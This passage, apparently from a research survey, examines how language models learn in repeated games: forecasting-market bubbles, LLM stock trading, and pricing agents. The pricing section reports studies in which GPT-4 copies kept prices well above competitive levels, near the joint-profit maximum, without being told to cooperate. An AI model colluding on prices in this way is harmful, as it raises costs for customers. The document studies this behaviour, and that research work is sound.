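Falling guesses are a sign that players are using feedback, but guesses can fall without players reasoning more deeply. If every player starts at 30 and then always picks two-thirds of the previous average, the guesses run 30, 20, 13.3, 8.9, 5.9 and 4.0. Each guess after the first is one step of reasoning from the previous average. To tell whether reasoning deepens, researchers have to measure each guess against the previous average instead of against 50. If that average was 24, a guess of 16 is one step and a guess of 10.7 is two.

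This helps interpret Teo's claim. A model can be static, in that it always applies the same rule, and still respond to feedback if the rule uses the latest results as input. Lu's models, which were older than Teo's, were responsive in this sense. Language models probably didn't lose that ability in between, so the flat contributions in the public goods game are more likely due to the game and the groups than to a general failure to react.

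Lu also tested models against players with a fixed strategy, and the models converged faster when there was less uncertainty about what the others would do. When two types of model with different depths of reasoning played together, both converged faster than when each played only with its own type. Games among identical players may therefore understate how quickly a model can adapt, which is another reason for caution with self-play.

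GAMA-Bench, released by Jen-tse Huang and colleagues in 2024, also had groups of models play a two-thirds contest over many rounds, along with a public goods game and several others. It was an early attempt to score models in games with more than two players. The models it first tested are long out of date, so its results are now mainly of historical interest.

### When learning leads to an equilibrium

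Even if a model learns from each round, play may not settle down, because the other players are also learning and changing how they play. Kang (2026), in *Reasonably reasoning AI agents avoid game-theoretic failures in zero-shot, provably*, proves that under certain conditions play must settle down "zero-shot", meaning without special training for the purpose. Existing tests had given mixed results, and Kang counts GAMA-Bench among those that often found play away from equilibrium.

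The theorem is about games that never end, in which players value later rounds a little less than earlier ones. Everyone knows the payoffs and sees every action. Each player has a list of strategies that the others might be using, gives each of them a probability, and revises the probabilities by Bayes' rule after every round. Three assumptions do most of the work:

- The strategy that the others are really using is on the list and starts with a probability above zero.
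- The evidence from actual play eventually rules out every strategy on the list that would call for a different plan.
- The game is not of the same type as rock-paper-scissors, in which players have to stay unpredictable and need not settle into a stable pattern.

A strategy in a repeated game is a complete plan that specifies what to do after any history of play. An opponent that learns changes its actions, but if its way of learning stays the same, it is still following a single strategy. Learning by the opponent is therefore less of a problem than it seems, because the player still has one fixed strategy to identify.

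Earlier theorems of this kind required players to choose the best response to their beliefs every time. Language models pick their words partly at random, so Kang assumes something looser. The model draws one strategy from its list, with the probabilities it currently gives them, and plays the best response to that one. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, the expected loss from doing this is at most

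$$1-\sum_g p(g)^2,$$

where $p(g)$ is the probability given to strategy $g$. If a player gives one strategy a probability of 0.9 and another 0.1, the loss is at most 0.18. At 0.99 and 0.01 it is at most 0.02. As the beliefs settle, the randomness costs less and less. At the same time, the predictions along the actual course of play become accurate. Each player then comes close to a best response to what the others are really doing, and when all players do so, they are close to a Nash equilibrium.

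The theorem does not specify how many rounds convergence takes or which of a repeated game's many equilibria the players reach. Real models may also not meet its conditions. Sobotka and colleagues found that models' beliefs respond less and less to new evidence within about ten rounds, which departs directly from Bayes' rule. Slow updating might only delay convergence, but the proof does not cover that case.

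Kang also analyses a simpler procedure called predict-then-act, which also raised payoffs in the inspection game. The model predicts the others' next move and picks the best response to it, without looking further ahead. If all players do this and break ties by a fixed rule, none of their moves are random. Under the first assumption, their predictions eventually become correct, and from then on everyone plays a best response to the others' actual moves, which is the definition of an equilibrium of the stage game.

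Reaching mutual defection in the prisoner's dilemma takes no learning. Defection is dominant, so predict-then-act leads both players to defect in round 1, even if every prediction is wrong. For the same reason, the procedure can't sustain cooperation. In Kang's version, each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 0 for mutual defection, while a player who defects against a cooperator gets 5 and the cooperator loses 5. A player who correctly predicts cooperation but looks only one round ahead will defect to earn 5 points instead of 3, without counting what happens in later rounds. If the opponent responds by defecting for three rounds, the defector earns at most 5 points over the four rounds, compared with 12 from steady cooperation.

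Kang tested these predictions by having two copies of Qwen 3.5-27B, an open model from 2026, play five games against each other. Each match had 200 guaranteed rounds, then a 75 per cent chance of continuing after each round, and each condition had 20 runs. In the first condition, the model chose directly, with its built-in reasoning switched off. The second added predict-then-act. In the third, the model picked the opponent's likely strategy from a list. The planning procedure then simulated several replies to that strategy and selected the one with the highest value.

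In each round of the promotion game, two sellers choose between a regular price, a promotion and a price war. In the Samaritan game, a helper decides whether to support a recipient, who can work or shirk. In the lemons game, a seller chooses high or low quality while a buyer decides whether to buy. The last two columns give the percentage of rounds 190 to 200 in which the planning condition followed the cooperative pattern.

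| Game | Equilibrium of a single round | Cooperative pattern | Planning, payoffs known | Planning, payoffs hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Both defect | Both cooperate | 99.5 | 72.7 |
| Battle of the Sexes | Either matching choice | Matching choices in a set pattern | 100.0 | 78.6 |
| Promotions | Both promote | Take turns promoting | 100.0 | 75.9 |
| Samaritan | Help, shirk | Help, work | 99.5 | 79.1 |
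| Lemons | Low quality, no purchase | High quality, purchase | 100.0 | 75.0 |

Models using direct choice or predict-then-act never followed the cooperative pattern when payoffs were known. When payoffs were hidden and each player saw only its own noisy earnings, they followed it at most 15 per cent of the time. On a looser measure that also counts the equilibria of a single round, they scored 100 per cent in every condition with known payoffs except direct choice in the lemons game, where they scored 0.

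The results match the theory, but they are weaker evidence of the model's own learning than the near-perfect scores suggest. In the cooperative test, the prompt described the cooperative pattern and told the model to expect its opponent to follow it, so the model did not have to discover cooperation from experience. The simulated comparison of replies also supplied the foresight that the other two conditions lacked. Both of the more elaborate conditions were built on the one with reasoning switched off, so the experiment does not show how Qwen 3.5 plays when it can simply think before each move.

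The looser measure barely tests learning. In the prisoner's dilemma, a model that defects in every round gets a full score even if it ignores the history of play.

### Telling learning from drift

A model's choices can change over the rounds for reasons unrelated to feedback. This drift can occur because the prompt gets longer, the round number goes up, or the model copies its own last answer with a small adjustment. Learning and drift can produce the same downward trend, so an experiment needs a comparison in which only one of them can occur.

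The simplest test is to have the same model play two fixed programs, one that chooses A 30 per cent of the time and another that chooses it 70 per cent of the time. The best response must differ between the two programs, which rules out the prisoner's dilemma. The model is learning from the record of play if its choices against the two programs diverge in the direction of the best responses, but not if they develop in the same way against both. Because these programs ignore the past, they can only show whether a model learns a frequency. Testing whether it learns how others react requires an opponent that reacts, such as tit-for-tat or a programmed trader that follows price trends.

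Removing the history from the prompt tests for drift directly. The prompt still gives the period as 5 of 6 but omits all earlier rounds. If guesses in a beauty contest also fall without the history, the fall is not a response to the other players' numbers. The model may have learned from its training data that guesses go down in this game. Sobotka and colleagues also left the history empty when they tested whether a model can find a game's equilibrium, so that the model had to work from the payoffs and could not copy the frequencies in past rounds.

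Shuffling the history keeps the content and changes only the order. Against an opponent that ignores the past, order carries no information. Take the two types from before, who play A with probabilities of 0.28 and 0.63, and a record of eight rounds with five As and three Bs. Starting from even odds, the odds on the first type become

$$\left(\frac{0.28}{0.63}\right)^5\left(\frac{0.72}{0.37}\right)^3\approx 0.13,$$

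which is a probability of about 11 per cent, in whatever order the rounds came. If a model's answer depends on whether the As come first or last, it is giving some rounds too much weight. The probes hinted at this in Llama, and a shuffled record would show whether it affects the choices.

The order of rounds matters when the opponent reacts to earlier moves. Shuffling the rounds of a match against tit-for-tat preserves how often it defected but destroys the link between each defection and the move that provoked it. A model that has learned how tit-for-tat works should therefore play worse with the shuffled record, while one that only counts defections should play the same. The researcher has to keep both players' choices from each round together, so that the shuffle doesn't create combinations that never occurred, and renumber the rounds afterwards, so that the model can't restore the original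 order.

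## Price paths in forecasting markets

Some experimental markets work much like a repeated beauty contest. Players forecast the price of an asset, their forecasts determine the price, and the new price is added to the record for the next round. The main result is the price path, the sequence of prices over one run.

### Six forecasts and one price

Hommes, Sonnemans and colleagues (2008), in *Expectations and bubbles in asset pricing experiments*, ran a market of this kind with people. Six players advise pension funds, which can either keep money in a bank at 5 per cent interest per period or buy a stock with an average dividend of 3. If $\bar f$ is the average of the six forecasts, the price is

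$$p=\frac{\bar f+3}{1.05}.$$

An investor who expects a dividend of 3 and a sale price of $\bar f$ for the stock expects to have $\bar f+3$ next period. The formula gives the bank deposit that would grow to the same sum by then.

The stock's fundamental value, which is its worth from dividends alone, is 60, because 60 in the bank also earns 3 per period. If all six players forecast 60, the price is 63/1.05, which is 60 again. If they all forecast 100, the price is 103/1.05, or about 98.1. A price far above the fundamental value therefore falls only slightly as long as players expect it to last.

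Players earn points for accuracy. A forecast that misses the price by $e$ earns

$$1300\left(1-\frac{e^2}{49}\right)$$

points, or nothing if $e$ is 7 or more. Suppose all six keep forecasting 100. Each misses by 1.9 and earns about 1,204 of the 1,300 points, so there is little incentive to change. A single player who forecasts 60 while the other five stay at 100 brings the price down to 91.7, misses it by almost 32 and earns nothing. That player's best forecast would be 97.7. Unlike the beauty contest, this game has no single winner, and it pays to agree with the others even when they are wrong about what the stock is worth.

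Players know the interest rate and the average dividend, so they could work out the value of 60. They also know the past prices, but they never see the price formula. They must forecast two periods ahead. When they forecast the price in period 8, the latest price they know is from period 6, and these forecasts set the price in period 7.

### Why the price returns so slowly

The beauty contest and the forecasting market are versions of one game, as Sonnemans and Tuinstra (2008), in *Positive expectations feedback experiments and number guessing games*, point out. In both, players try to hit a target of the form

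$$\text{target}=\alpha+\beta\times\text{average guess}.$$

In the usual beauty contest, α is 0 and β is 2/3. In the market, α is 3/1.05 and β is 1/1.05, or about 0.952. If everyone repeats the last result, each round multiplies the distance from equilibrium by β. After ten rounds, 61 per cent of the initial gap remains in the market, compared with under 2 per cent in the beauty contest.

Human groups in repeated beauty contests usually get close to equilibrium within four or five rounds, while groups in forecasting markets get there slowly or not at all. The two designs differ in the size of β, in what players know and in how they earn money, so Sonnemans and Tuinstra ran new experiments to separate the effects of these differences. They concluded that the size of β was essential.

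Many players do more than repeat the last price, though. Some expect the latest trend to continue. The table shows the formula's results if the first two prices are 60 and 62 and all six players then follow the same rule.

| Forecast | Period 3 | Period 4 | Period 5 | Period 6 | Period 7 | Period 8 | Period 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last price | 61.9 | 61.8 | 61.7 | 61.6 | 61.6 | 61.5 | 61.4 |
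| Last price plus the last change | 63.8 | 65.4 | 66.6 | 67.4 | 67.9 | 67.9 | 67.6 |
| Last price plus twice the last change | 65.7 | 72.5 | 84.9 | 107.2 | 147.6 | 220.3 | 351.0 |

The third rule just extends a straight line through the last two prices to the period that players have to forecast, which is two periods after the last price. Because that forecast sets the price one period earlier, the price moves as far in one period as the line would take it in two, and the next line is steeper. In general, if players forecast by adding $g$ times the last change to the last price, the price eventually returns to 60 when $g$ is below 1.05 and keeps moving further away when $g$ is above 1.05.

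### Positive and negative feedback

A market has positive feedback if higher forecasts raise the price, as they do here, and negative feedback if higher forecasts lower it. For example, farmers who expect a high price for their crop grow more of it, and the extra supply pushes the price down.

Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025), in *Can Generative AI agents behave like humans?*, tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 under both kinds of feedback, following a 2009 experiment with people. Six copies of a model forecast one period ahead for 50 periods, and the prompt explained which way the feedback ran. The positive version used the formula above plus a small random shock. In the negative version, the price was

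$$p=\frac{123-\bar f}{1.05}$$

plus the shock. Forecasts of 60 again produce a price of 60, but forecasts of 100 produce 21.9. If players repeat that price, the next one is 96.3, so the gap shrinks at the same slow rate as before while the price jumps from one side of 60 to the other. The difference lies in what a shared mistake costs. Six players who all forecast 100 earn about 1,204 points each under positive feedback and nothing under negative feedback, where anyone who forecasts a low price instead does better.

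People in the negative feedback market typically settled near 60 within ten periods. GPT-4 took 10 to 15 periods and GPT-3.5 about 25, with swings that sometimes grew before they died out. Under positive feedback, people fluctuated for much longer, GPT-4 quickly settled slightly above 60, and GPT-3.5 produced long, slow swings.

To compare forecasting rules, del Rio-Chanona and colleagues fitted the following equation to each player:

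$$f_t=\alpha_1p_{t-1}+\alpha_2f_{t-1}+(1-\alpha_1-\alpha_2)\,60+\beta\,(p_{t-1}-p_{t-2}).$$

Here $f_t$ is the player's forecast for period $t$ and $p_{t-1}$ is the last price. The first three terms combine the last price, the player's last forecast and the fundamental value. β measures trend-following, and for people it averaged 0.67 under positive feedback and 0 under negative feedback. GPT-4's values were close to these and GPT-3.5's were higher under positive feedback, so both models distinguished the two kinds of market. Copies of the same model were also more alike than people were.

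Whether GPT-4 converged depended on its "memory", the number of its previous messages, including its reasoning, that it could reread. It failed to converge under either kind of feedback with one message, but converged under both with three or five. Every prompt contained the full series of prices and the model's own forecasts, so with one message the model evidently lacked something other than data, perhaps a reminder of the rule it had been using.

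This finding may not extend to other models or games. In the traffic game described earlier, GPT-4o played more erratically when it could reread its whole conversation. Memory length made little difference in a 2026 study of a similar market, which tested three newer models with memories of zero, two and four messages. The resemblance to people also partly reflects selection, since del Rio-Chanona and colleagues illustrated it with the settings that seemed to match human markets best.

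Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues look most closely at the end of one long price rise among six GPT-3.5 agents. In period 39, one agent lowered its forecast by 2.5 while writing that it expected the price to keep rising. This stopped the rise, and the other agents gradually followed the price down. The researchers attribute the lower forecast to randomness in the model's answers. The second rule in the table above also produces a peak and a decline without any change of mind, so a turning point alone is poor evidence that players have recognised a bubble.

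### A market with real trades

In *LLM Trading* (Henning, Ojha and colleagues, 2025), the models bought and sold shares, whereas forecasters do not risk any money on the stock itself. Each trader started with 100 units of cash and four shares. Cash earned 5 per cent per period, and each share paid a dividend of 0.4 or 1 with equal probability. After 30 periods, each share converted to 14 units of cash. The fundamental value was 14 throughout, because the average dividend of 0.7 is 5 per cent of 14. In each period, the computer collected all orders and chose the price at which the most shares could trade.

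Henning and colleagues ran three markets for each of six models, with 20 copies of the model in each market, and compared them with 19 human markets. They measured the average squared distance of the price from 14. The table gives the square root of that average, which is in the same units as the price. Its second column comes from *Dissecting AI Trading* (Ouyang and Sui, 2026), which used almost the same market with 14 models and 20 periods.

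| Typical distance from 14 | Henning and colleagues | Ouyang and Sui |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.7 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4o | 0.9 | 5.3 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.8 | – |
| Mistral Large | 2.4 | – |
| Grok-2 | 4.2 | – |
| GPT-3.5 | 5.1 | – |
| People, average price path | 20.7 | – |

All six models stayed much closer to the fundamental value than people did, and Henning and colleagues warn against using models in place of people in such experiments. Their advice is sound. Even the least accurate model in the second study, Llama 3.1 70B, had a typical distance of 10.7 from the fundamental value, about half the human figure, although its markets also had ten fewer periods in which prices could diverge.

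The more specific finding that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o trade like textbook investors is less certain. Both strayed about six times as far from 14 in the second study as in the first, even though the second study's prompt stated that the stock was always worth exactly 14. That prompt also showed market results for only the last three periods, which may have drawn attention to recent trends, but neither paper tests this. Averaged over all models, prices in the second study rose above 14 and then fell back, much as they do in human markets.

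The distance from 14 also doesn't show whether the price was too high or too low. Copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro traded well below 14 and then moved back up towards it. Copies of Mistral Large first traded above 14 and then below it near the end. The distances are similar, but only Mistral Large's prices look like a bubble followed by a crash.

### Fifteen models in the forecasting market

These early results suggested that markets of language models would be calmer than human ones. In *Machine Spirits* (April 2026), Saxena, Pangallo and colleagues found that this depends heavily on the model. They ran the two-period forecasting market of 2008 for 50 periods, with six copies of one model at a time. They tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google, Alibaba, DeepSeek and the research institute Ai2. Google and OpenAI have since released much stronger models.

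Saxena and colleagues count a run as a bubble if the price stays above 300, five times the fundamental value, for at least three periods in a row. Because no definition is generally accepted, they also tried other thresholds and durations, and a rule based on the average price. These alternatives classified the runs in nearly the same way. Forecasts could not exceed 1,000, but players learned of this limit only if they tried to exceed it.

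The models fall into three groups. Five formed bubbles, four of them in every run. Seven never did, but their prices drifted or fluctuated, and most of their forecasts were biased, meaning they differed systematically from the prices that followed. The remaining three, GPT-5 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 3 Flash, stayed at or very near 60. Gemini 3 Flash forecast exactly 60 every time.

The table shows some models from each group, with the 2008 human results for comparison. The last two columns cover only runs with a bubble. They give the number of periods from the start of the first bubble to its peak, and from the peak until the price had fallen by half.

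| | Runs | Runs with a bubble (%) | Average price | Average highest price | Periods to peak | Periods to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3-mini | 6 | 100 | 430 | 913 | 7.5 | 13.7 |
| OLMO-Think | 17 | 100 | 425 | 954 | 6.8 | 6.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 20 | 100 | 255 | 919 | 6.6 | 8.6 |
| o3 | 6 | 100 | 145 | 810 | 8.2 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | 15 | 40 | 187 | 428 | 12.7 | 12.3 |
| People | 6 | 83 | 204 | 790 | 15.6 | 3.2 |
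| GPT-4o Mini | 6 | 0 | 76 | 95 | – | – |
| GPT-4.1 | 6 | 0 | 60 | 66 | – | – |
| GPT-5 Mini | 6 | 0 | 61 | 61 | – | – |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 6 | 0 | 60 | 60 | – | – |

The most convincing evidence on what produces a bubble comes from Qwen3-14B, an open model whose written reasoning can be switched off. It formed a bubble in all 20 runs with reasoning and in none of the 40 runs without it. When the prompt encouraged the model to look for curved trends, such as exponential growth, bubbles formed in 52 per cent of another 40 runs, still without reasoning. Reasoning moved this model further from the fundamental value, apparently because it made the model better at extending a trend. Saxena and colleagues relate bubbles to a middling level of capability combined with bold forecasts.

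They also report that agents in bubble runs more often describe non-linear extrapolation. These models may have reached their bold forecasts that way, but the straight-line rule in the earlier table shows that the formula does not require non-linear extrapolation. The size of the forecast matters more than the method used to make it. GPT-4.1, for example, often described non-linear methods but tempered its forecasts as prices rose, and it never formed a bubble.

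These results are compatible with those of Henning and colleagues, because the two studies used different models and different incentives. A trader who buys a share for 40 loses money unless someone else pays more for it before the end, whereas a forecaster who correctly predicts a price of 400 earns full points whatever the stock is worth. The trading market also has a known last period, when every share is converted to 14 units of cash, while the forecasting market has no such endpoint to anchor prices.

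### What a single forecast or an average would miss

In the forecasting market, a model's first forecast is a poor guide to how it will behave, because differences in reasoning show up only as players respond to a series of prices. The instructions suggest that early prices will lie between 0 and 100. Starting from an average of 50, a level-1 player forecasts 53/1.05, or 50.5, and a level-2 player forecasts 50.9. These forecasts are much harder to tell apart than the corresponding choices in the beauty contest, 33.3 and 22.2.

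Averaging prices over a whole run can also hide differences in how well models value the stock. Gemini 3 Flash's price stayed at 60 throughout, while GPT-4.1's averaged 60 but moved above and below it, and about four-fifths of GPT-4.1's agents made biased forecasts. Hardly any of Qwen3-32B's runs resemble its average, because some had large bubbles and others were calm.

Bubbles among copies of o3 rose about as high as human ones and then collapsed about as quickly, and the share of runs with a bubble looks similar. But o3's bubbles took about eight periods to peak, while human ones took almost 16. A researcher who wants to use o3 in place of people would have to explain this difference.

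The path can also show whether a rising price is consistent with accurate expectations. Suppose the price follows

$$p_t=60+c\cdot1.05^t$$

for some positive $c$. If everyone forecasts this path, the formula produces exactly this path, so nobody makes an error. Economists call it a rational bubble. Its distance from 60 grows by 5 per cent per period, just fast enough to make up for the stock's low dividend relative to its price. Saxena and colleagues call a bubble speculative if the distance grows significantly faster. Nearly all of Qwen3-14B's bubbles passed this test, but only one in six of o3's did.

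The result for o3 reflects the limits of the test more than the nature of the bubbles. A gap that grows by 5 per cent per period takes about 14 periods to double, but o3's prices climbed from ordinary levels to about 810 in eight periods, so the rise cannot be a rational bubble. The test uses only the periods before the rise first slows, so a short, uneven climb may leave too few observations for a significant result.

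A price path still combines six sets of forecasts, and the same path can come from players who agree or from players whose errors cancel out. For one period, the average squared error splits into two parts:

$$\frac16\sum_h(f_h-p)^2=\frac16\sum_h(f_h-\bar f)^2+(\bar f-p)^2,$$

where $f_h$ is the forecast of player $h$. The first part measures disagreement among the players, and the second measures the error they share. If the price is 90 and all six players forecast 100, the average squared error is 100, and all of it is shared. If three forecast 80 and three forecast 100, it is also 100, but all of it is disagreement. In most of the models that formed bubbles, the shared part was larger, as it was for people. Their agents mostly went wrong together.

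### Six different models in one market

Each market in the last table contained copies of a single model. For every model except Qwen3-32B, either all of these markets formed bubbles or none did. Saxena and colleagues then ran a market 50 times with six different models: Qwen3-14B and OLMO-Think, whose single-model markets always formed bubbles, and R1-Llama, Gemma, GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash, whose single-model markets never did.

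Bubbles formed in 26 of the 50 runs. The large price swings came in the first 25 periods in 15 of these runs, continued throughout in five, and came only in the second half in six. Of the other 24 runs, 15 were calm and nine had smaller fluctuations. Results also varied at lower sampling temperatures, and bubbles formed in 11 of 20 runs at the lowest setting, so highly random answers are not the main reason the runs differed.

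Short tests can miss bubbles. In the six runs with late bubbles, a researcher who stopped after 25 periods would have seen only a fairly stable market. Prices may be calm at the start because the players have settled on a price, or because no chance movement has yet been large enough for the trend-followers to build on.

The trading studies found the same kind of variation. When Henning and colleagues mixed their six models in one market, prices stayed near 14 in two runs, but a bubble formed in the third. Ouyang and Sui split markets evenly between two models. When DeepSeek V3 traded only with copies of itself, prices stayed almost exactly at 14, and adding it to a market with GPT-4o Mini made prices much steadier. Some other mixtures were about as unstable as a market containing only the less stable model.

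In the forecasting market, if GPT-5 Mini and Gemini 3 Flash had both kept forecasting 60, the price could not have gone above about 655, even with the other four models forecasting the maximum of 1,000. The bubbles went well above that, which also shows that at least one of these two steady models changed its behaviour.

### The same model in different company

Saxena and colleagues placed one copy of GPT-5 Mini or Gemini 3 Flash among five copies of Qwen3-14B. Both models began by forecasting the fundamental value, as they had when playing only with copies of themselves, but switched to following the trend when the price moved away from 60.

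This is the most important result in the study because it changes how to interpret the flat line in the earlier experiment. A model that forecasts 60 in every period might be following a fixed rule of forecasting what the stock is worth, or it might be forecasting the price it expects, which happens to be 60 among six copies of itself. Both produce the same path in self-play, so it took games with other players to show that these two models were closer to forecasting the price they expected.

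Self-play can make a model seem to have settled on a forecasting rule because perfect forecasts give it no reason to try another. When six copies forecast 60, the price is 60 and each copy earns the full 1,300 points. Economists have long modelled people as switching between forecasting rules according to how well each has recently performed, and a player of that kind never switches while its current rule is perfect. Fifty identical rounds therefore provide hardly more evidence about how the model adapts than the first few, and more runs of the same market would not help.

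Markets of six Qwen3-14B copies formed a bubble in every run, but each copy was responding to five others that also extended trends. Those runs cannot show whether the model would have forecast 60 if the price had stayed at 60.

Gemini 3 Flash adapted better than GPT-5 Mini. Gemini earned an average of 535.5 points per period over 15 runs, compared with 387.9 for the Qwen agents around it, while GPT-5 Mini earned 320.1, compared with 405.8 for its Qwen partners. According to their written explanations, GPT-5 Mini first blended the fundamental value with the trend and only later relied on the trend alone, while Gemini soon began to predict what the other players would forecast. This fits the scores, since a player who keeps forecasting 60 during a bubble earns nothing. But Gemini would also have earned more than GPT-5 Mini if it had only followed the trend sooner, so its higher score does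 not prove that it reasoned about the other players.

Gemini may also have had an advantage from its training. Its explanations sometimes mentioned the price formula, which was not in the prompt, and it could identify the 2008 experiment when Saxena and colleagues showed it the instructions. It forecast 60 among copies of itself, so it was not simply reproducing the published result. But its score in this market partly reflects knowledge that Qwen3-14B seems to have lacked.

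Better forecasting by one player did not make the market calmer. A player who correctly expects the others to forecast a higher price will also forecast a higher price, which helps push the price up. With Gemini as the sixth player, the price took 6.1 periods to peak and 5.9 to fall by half, compared with 6.6 and 8.6 among six Qwen agents. With GPT-5 Mini, the rise and the fall each took 9.2 periods. The slower rise makes sense because forecasts that stay partly anchored to 60 pull the average down.

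All this evidence comes from two models and one kind of partner. A further experiment could replace the Qwen agents with five programs that forecast 60 for 20 periods, then gradually raise their forecasts, and later return to 60. The period in which the tested model left 60 would show how much evidence it needs before it changes its rule, and the final periods would show whether it changes back.

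## Price paths in competition between sellers

Unlike a forecaster, a seller earns more when the price is high. If language models set prices for competing shops and those prices stay high for hundreds of periods, the models may have learned to avoid competing with each other, or they may have stopped trying new prices.

### Undercutting

In Bertrand competition, several sellers of the same product set their prices at the same time, and the one with the lowest price gets all the customers. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* points out that the model suits online markets for identical goods.

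Sellers A and B from the earlier example compete in this way. A unit costs them 1 euro, they charge whole euros, and there are ten customers. If both charge 6 euros, each earns 25. A can then drop to 5, sell all ten units and earn 40. Undercutting also raises profit when both charge 5 or 4. When both charge 3, each earns 10, and a seller who drops to 2 still earns 10, so undercutting gains nothing. The one-shot equilibria are for both to charge 1, 2 or 3 euros.

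In general, if $n$ sellers all charge $k$ price steps above cost, each earns $k/n$ steps per customer in the market, and a seller who undercuts the others by one step earns $k-1$. Undercutting does not pay as long as

$$k\le\frac{n}{n-1}.$$

When sellers set prices in fixed steps, the equilibrium price can be two steps above cost with two sellers, and one step above cost with three or more. The smaller the steps, the closer the equilibrium price is to cost.

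Repetition can sustain higher prices, as it can sustain cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose B responds to any price cut by charging 1 euro in every later round. A can then earn 25 euros in every round by staying at 6 euros, or 40 euros once by cutting its price. By the threshold used earlier, staying at 6 euros pays if the chance of another round is at least (40 − 25)/40, or 0.375.

### The price-elevation index

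When products differ slightly, a seller who charges more than its rival loses some customers but not all, so the equilibrium price is clearly above cost. To compare markets, researchers place the price $p$ on a scale between two benchmarks:

$$\Delta=\frac{p-p_{\text{Nash}}}{p_{\text{joint}}-p_{\text{Nash}}}.$$

Here $p_{\text{Nash}}$ is the one-shot equilibrium price, and $p_{\text{joint}}$ is the price a single owner of both shops would charge to maximise their joint profit. An index of 0 means competitive prices, and 1 means prices that maximise joint profit. In markets where the cheapest seller gets all the customers, researchers usually set 0 at cost and 1 at the highest price customers will pay.

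Several studies use the same market, with two slightly different products and a cost of 1 per unit. The equilibrium price is 1.473, at which each seller earns 22.3 per period. The joint-profit price is 1.925, at which each earns 33.8. A price of 1.70 is about halfway between the two, which gives an index of about 0.5. A seller that drops from 1.925 to about 1.66 while the other stays put earns 41.2 in that period, so each still has an incentive to undercut.

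The index can exceed 1, but sellers who both price above 1.925 earn less than they could. Luo and colleagues used a profit scale, which avoids this ambiguity.

### Two copies of GPT-4

Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, had two copies of GPT-4 compete in this market for 300 periods. They ran the main experiment in December 2023 and January 2024, so the price levels are now of historical interest, but later studies have built on the design. The prompt listed both sellers' prices and the model's own sales and profits for the last 100 periods, along with plans and insights the model had written one period earlier. They instructed each model to seek the highest long-run profit and did not suggest cooperating with the rival.

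Fish and colleagues compared two wordings, with 21 runs each. In the first, they told the model not to do anything that would undermine profitability. In the second, they mentioned that pricing below the competitor usually leads to more sales. Both led to prices above the equilibrium. The average price was 1.69, an index of 0.48, with the second wording. Prices were much higher with the first, sometimes above 1.925, and profits came close to the joint maximum. When a seller given the first wording competed against one given the second, the seller with the second wording charged less and earned more. The best wording for a pair of sellers is therefore not the best for a seller acting alone.

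Newer models do not always behave this way. The consultancy Keystone had copies of GPT-4o and o3-mini compete in longer runs, and prices settled at the competitive level. Keystone says the main differences from the original experiment are the newer models and the longer runs. Newer models alone probably do not explain the result, because Fish and colleagues repeated the first wording with GPT-5.2 in February 2026 and found an average price of 1.79, an index of 0.70.

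Fish and colleagues also tested whether the models' written plans affect their prices. They rewound finished runs to an early period, replaced the model's plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war, and let it choose a price again. In 3,024 trials, the price was 0.039 higher on average than in the original run. Sentences about undercutting lowered it by 0.038 on average in another 4,032 trials. Both replacements also erased the model's insights, which could have affected the price by itself but cannot explain why prices rose in one set of trials and fell in the other.

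The plans therefore influence the price. It is less clear whether fear of a price war kept prices high in the original runs, since only 239 of the 88,419 sentences in the models' plans mentioned a price war.

### What the seller sees

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, published in October, examined which parts of such a design keep prices high. Most of their experiments used Gemini 3 Flash, which has stronger successors. They compared two kinds of seller:

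- The raw-history seller follows the design of Fish and colleagues. It names one price per period after reading a list of past periods that includes the rival's prices.
- The summary seller sees one row for each price it has tried, with its own average sales and profit at that price. It never sees the rival's prices. Its answer is a probability for each of 21 prices, and a program draws its actual prices from these for the next 25 or 50 periods.

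In the main market, the cheapest seller gets all 1,000 customers. A unit costs 0.10, customers pay at most 0.36, and the 21 prices are 0.013 apart. The one-shot equilibria are 0.100, 0.113 and 0.126, by the same reasoning as for sellers A and B.

When two raw-history sellers competed, the lower of their two prices averaged 0.322 towards the end of the runs, an index of 0.85. When two summary sellers competed, the lower price averaged 0.113, an index of 0.05. The first result comes from five runs of 300 periods, and the second from ten runs of 2,000 periods for each of the two updating intervals.

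Bichler and colleagues picked the 25-period version from a set of candidates partly because it played close to equilibrium against itself, so its low prices were to be expected. They picked the 50-period version for its high profits and high prices, after excluding candidates that learned poorly, but its prices ended at the same low level.

The two kinds of seller differ in several ways. To separate the effects of these differences, Bichler and colleagues changed the raw-history seller step by step, again in the market where products differ slightly. Each row of the table averages the last 100 periods of five self-play runs.

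| Model's answer | History | Rival's price | Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any price | Raw | Shown | 0.97 |
| One of 21 prices | Raw | Shown | 1.09 |
| Probabilities for 21 prices | Raw | Shown | 1.07 |
| One of 21 prices | Raw, last 5 periods only | Shown | 1.13 |
| One of 21 prices, kept for 50 periods | Raw | Shown | 1.00 |
| Probabilities, kept for 50 periods | Raw | Shown | 1.04 |
| Any price | Raw | Hidden | 0.56 |
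| Any price | Summary | Shown | 0.53 |
| Any price | Summary | Hidden | 0.31 |
| One of 21 prices | Summary | Hidden | 0.34 |
| Probabilities for 21 prices | Summary | Hidden | 0.24 |
| Probabilities, kept for 50 periods | Summary | Hidden | 0.14 |

The form of the model's answer made little difference as long as the model saw a raw history that included the rival's prices. Together, hiding the rival's price and summarising the history lowered the index from 0.97 to 0.31, about four-fifths of the whole drop to 0.14. The values slightly above 1 partly reflect the benchmarks chosen for the 21-price version, and the sellers with those values earned no more than the ones in the first row.

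A shorter history did not lower prices, so the summary's effect must have another cause. The summary probably matters because it groups the past by price and loses the order of events. A seller reading a table of averages cannot see, as it could in a raw history, that it cut its price in one period and its rival followed in the next.

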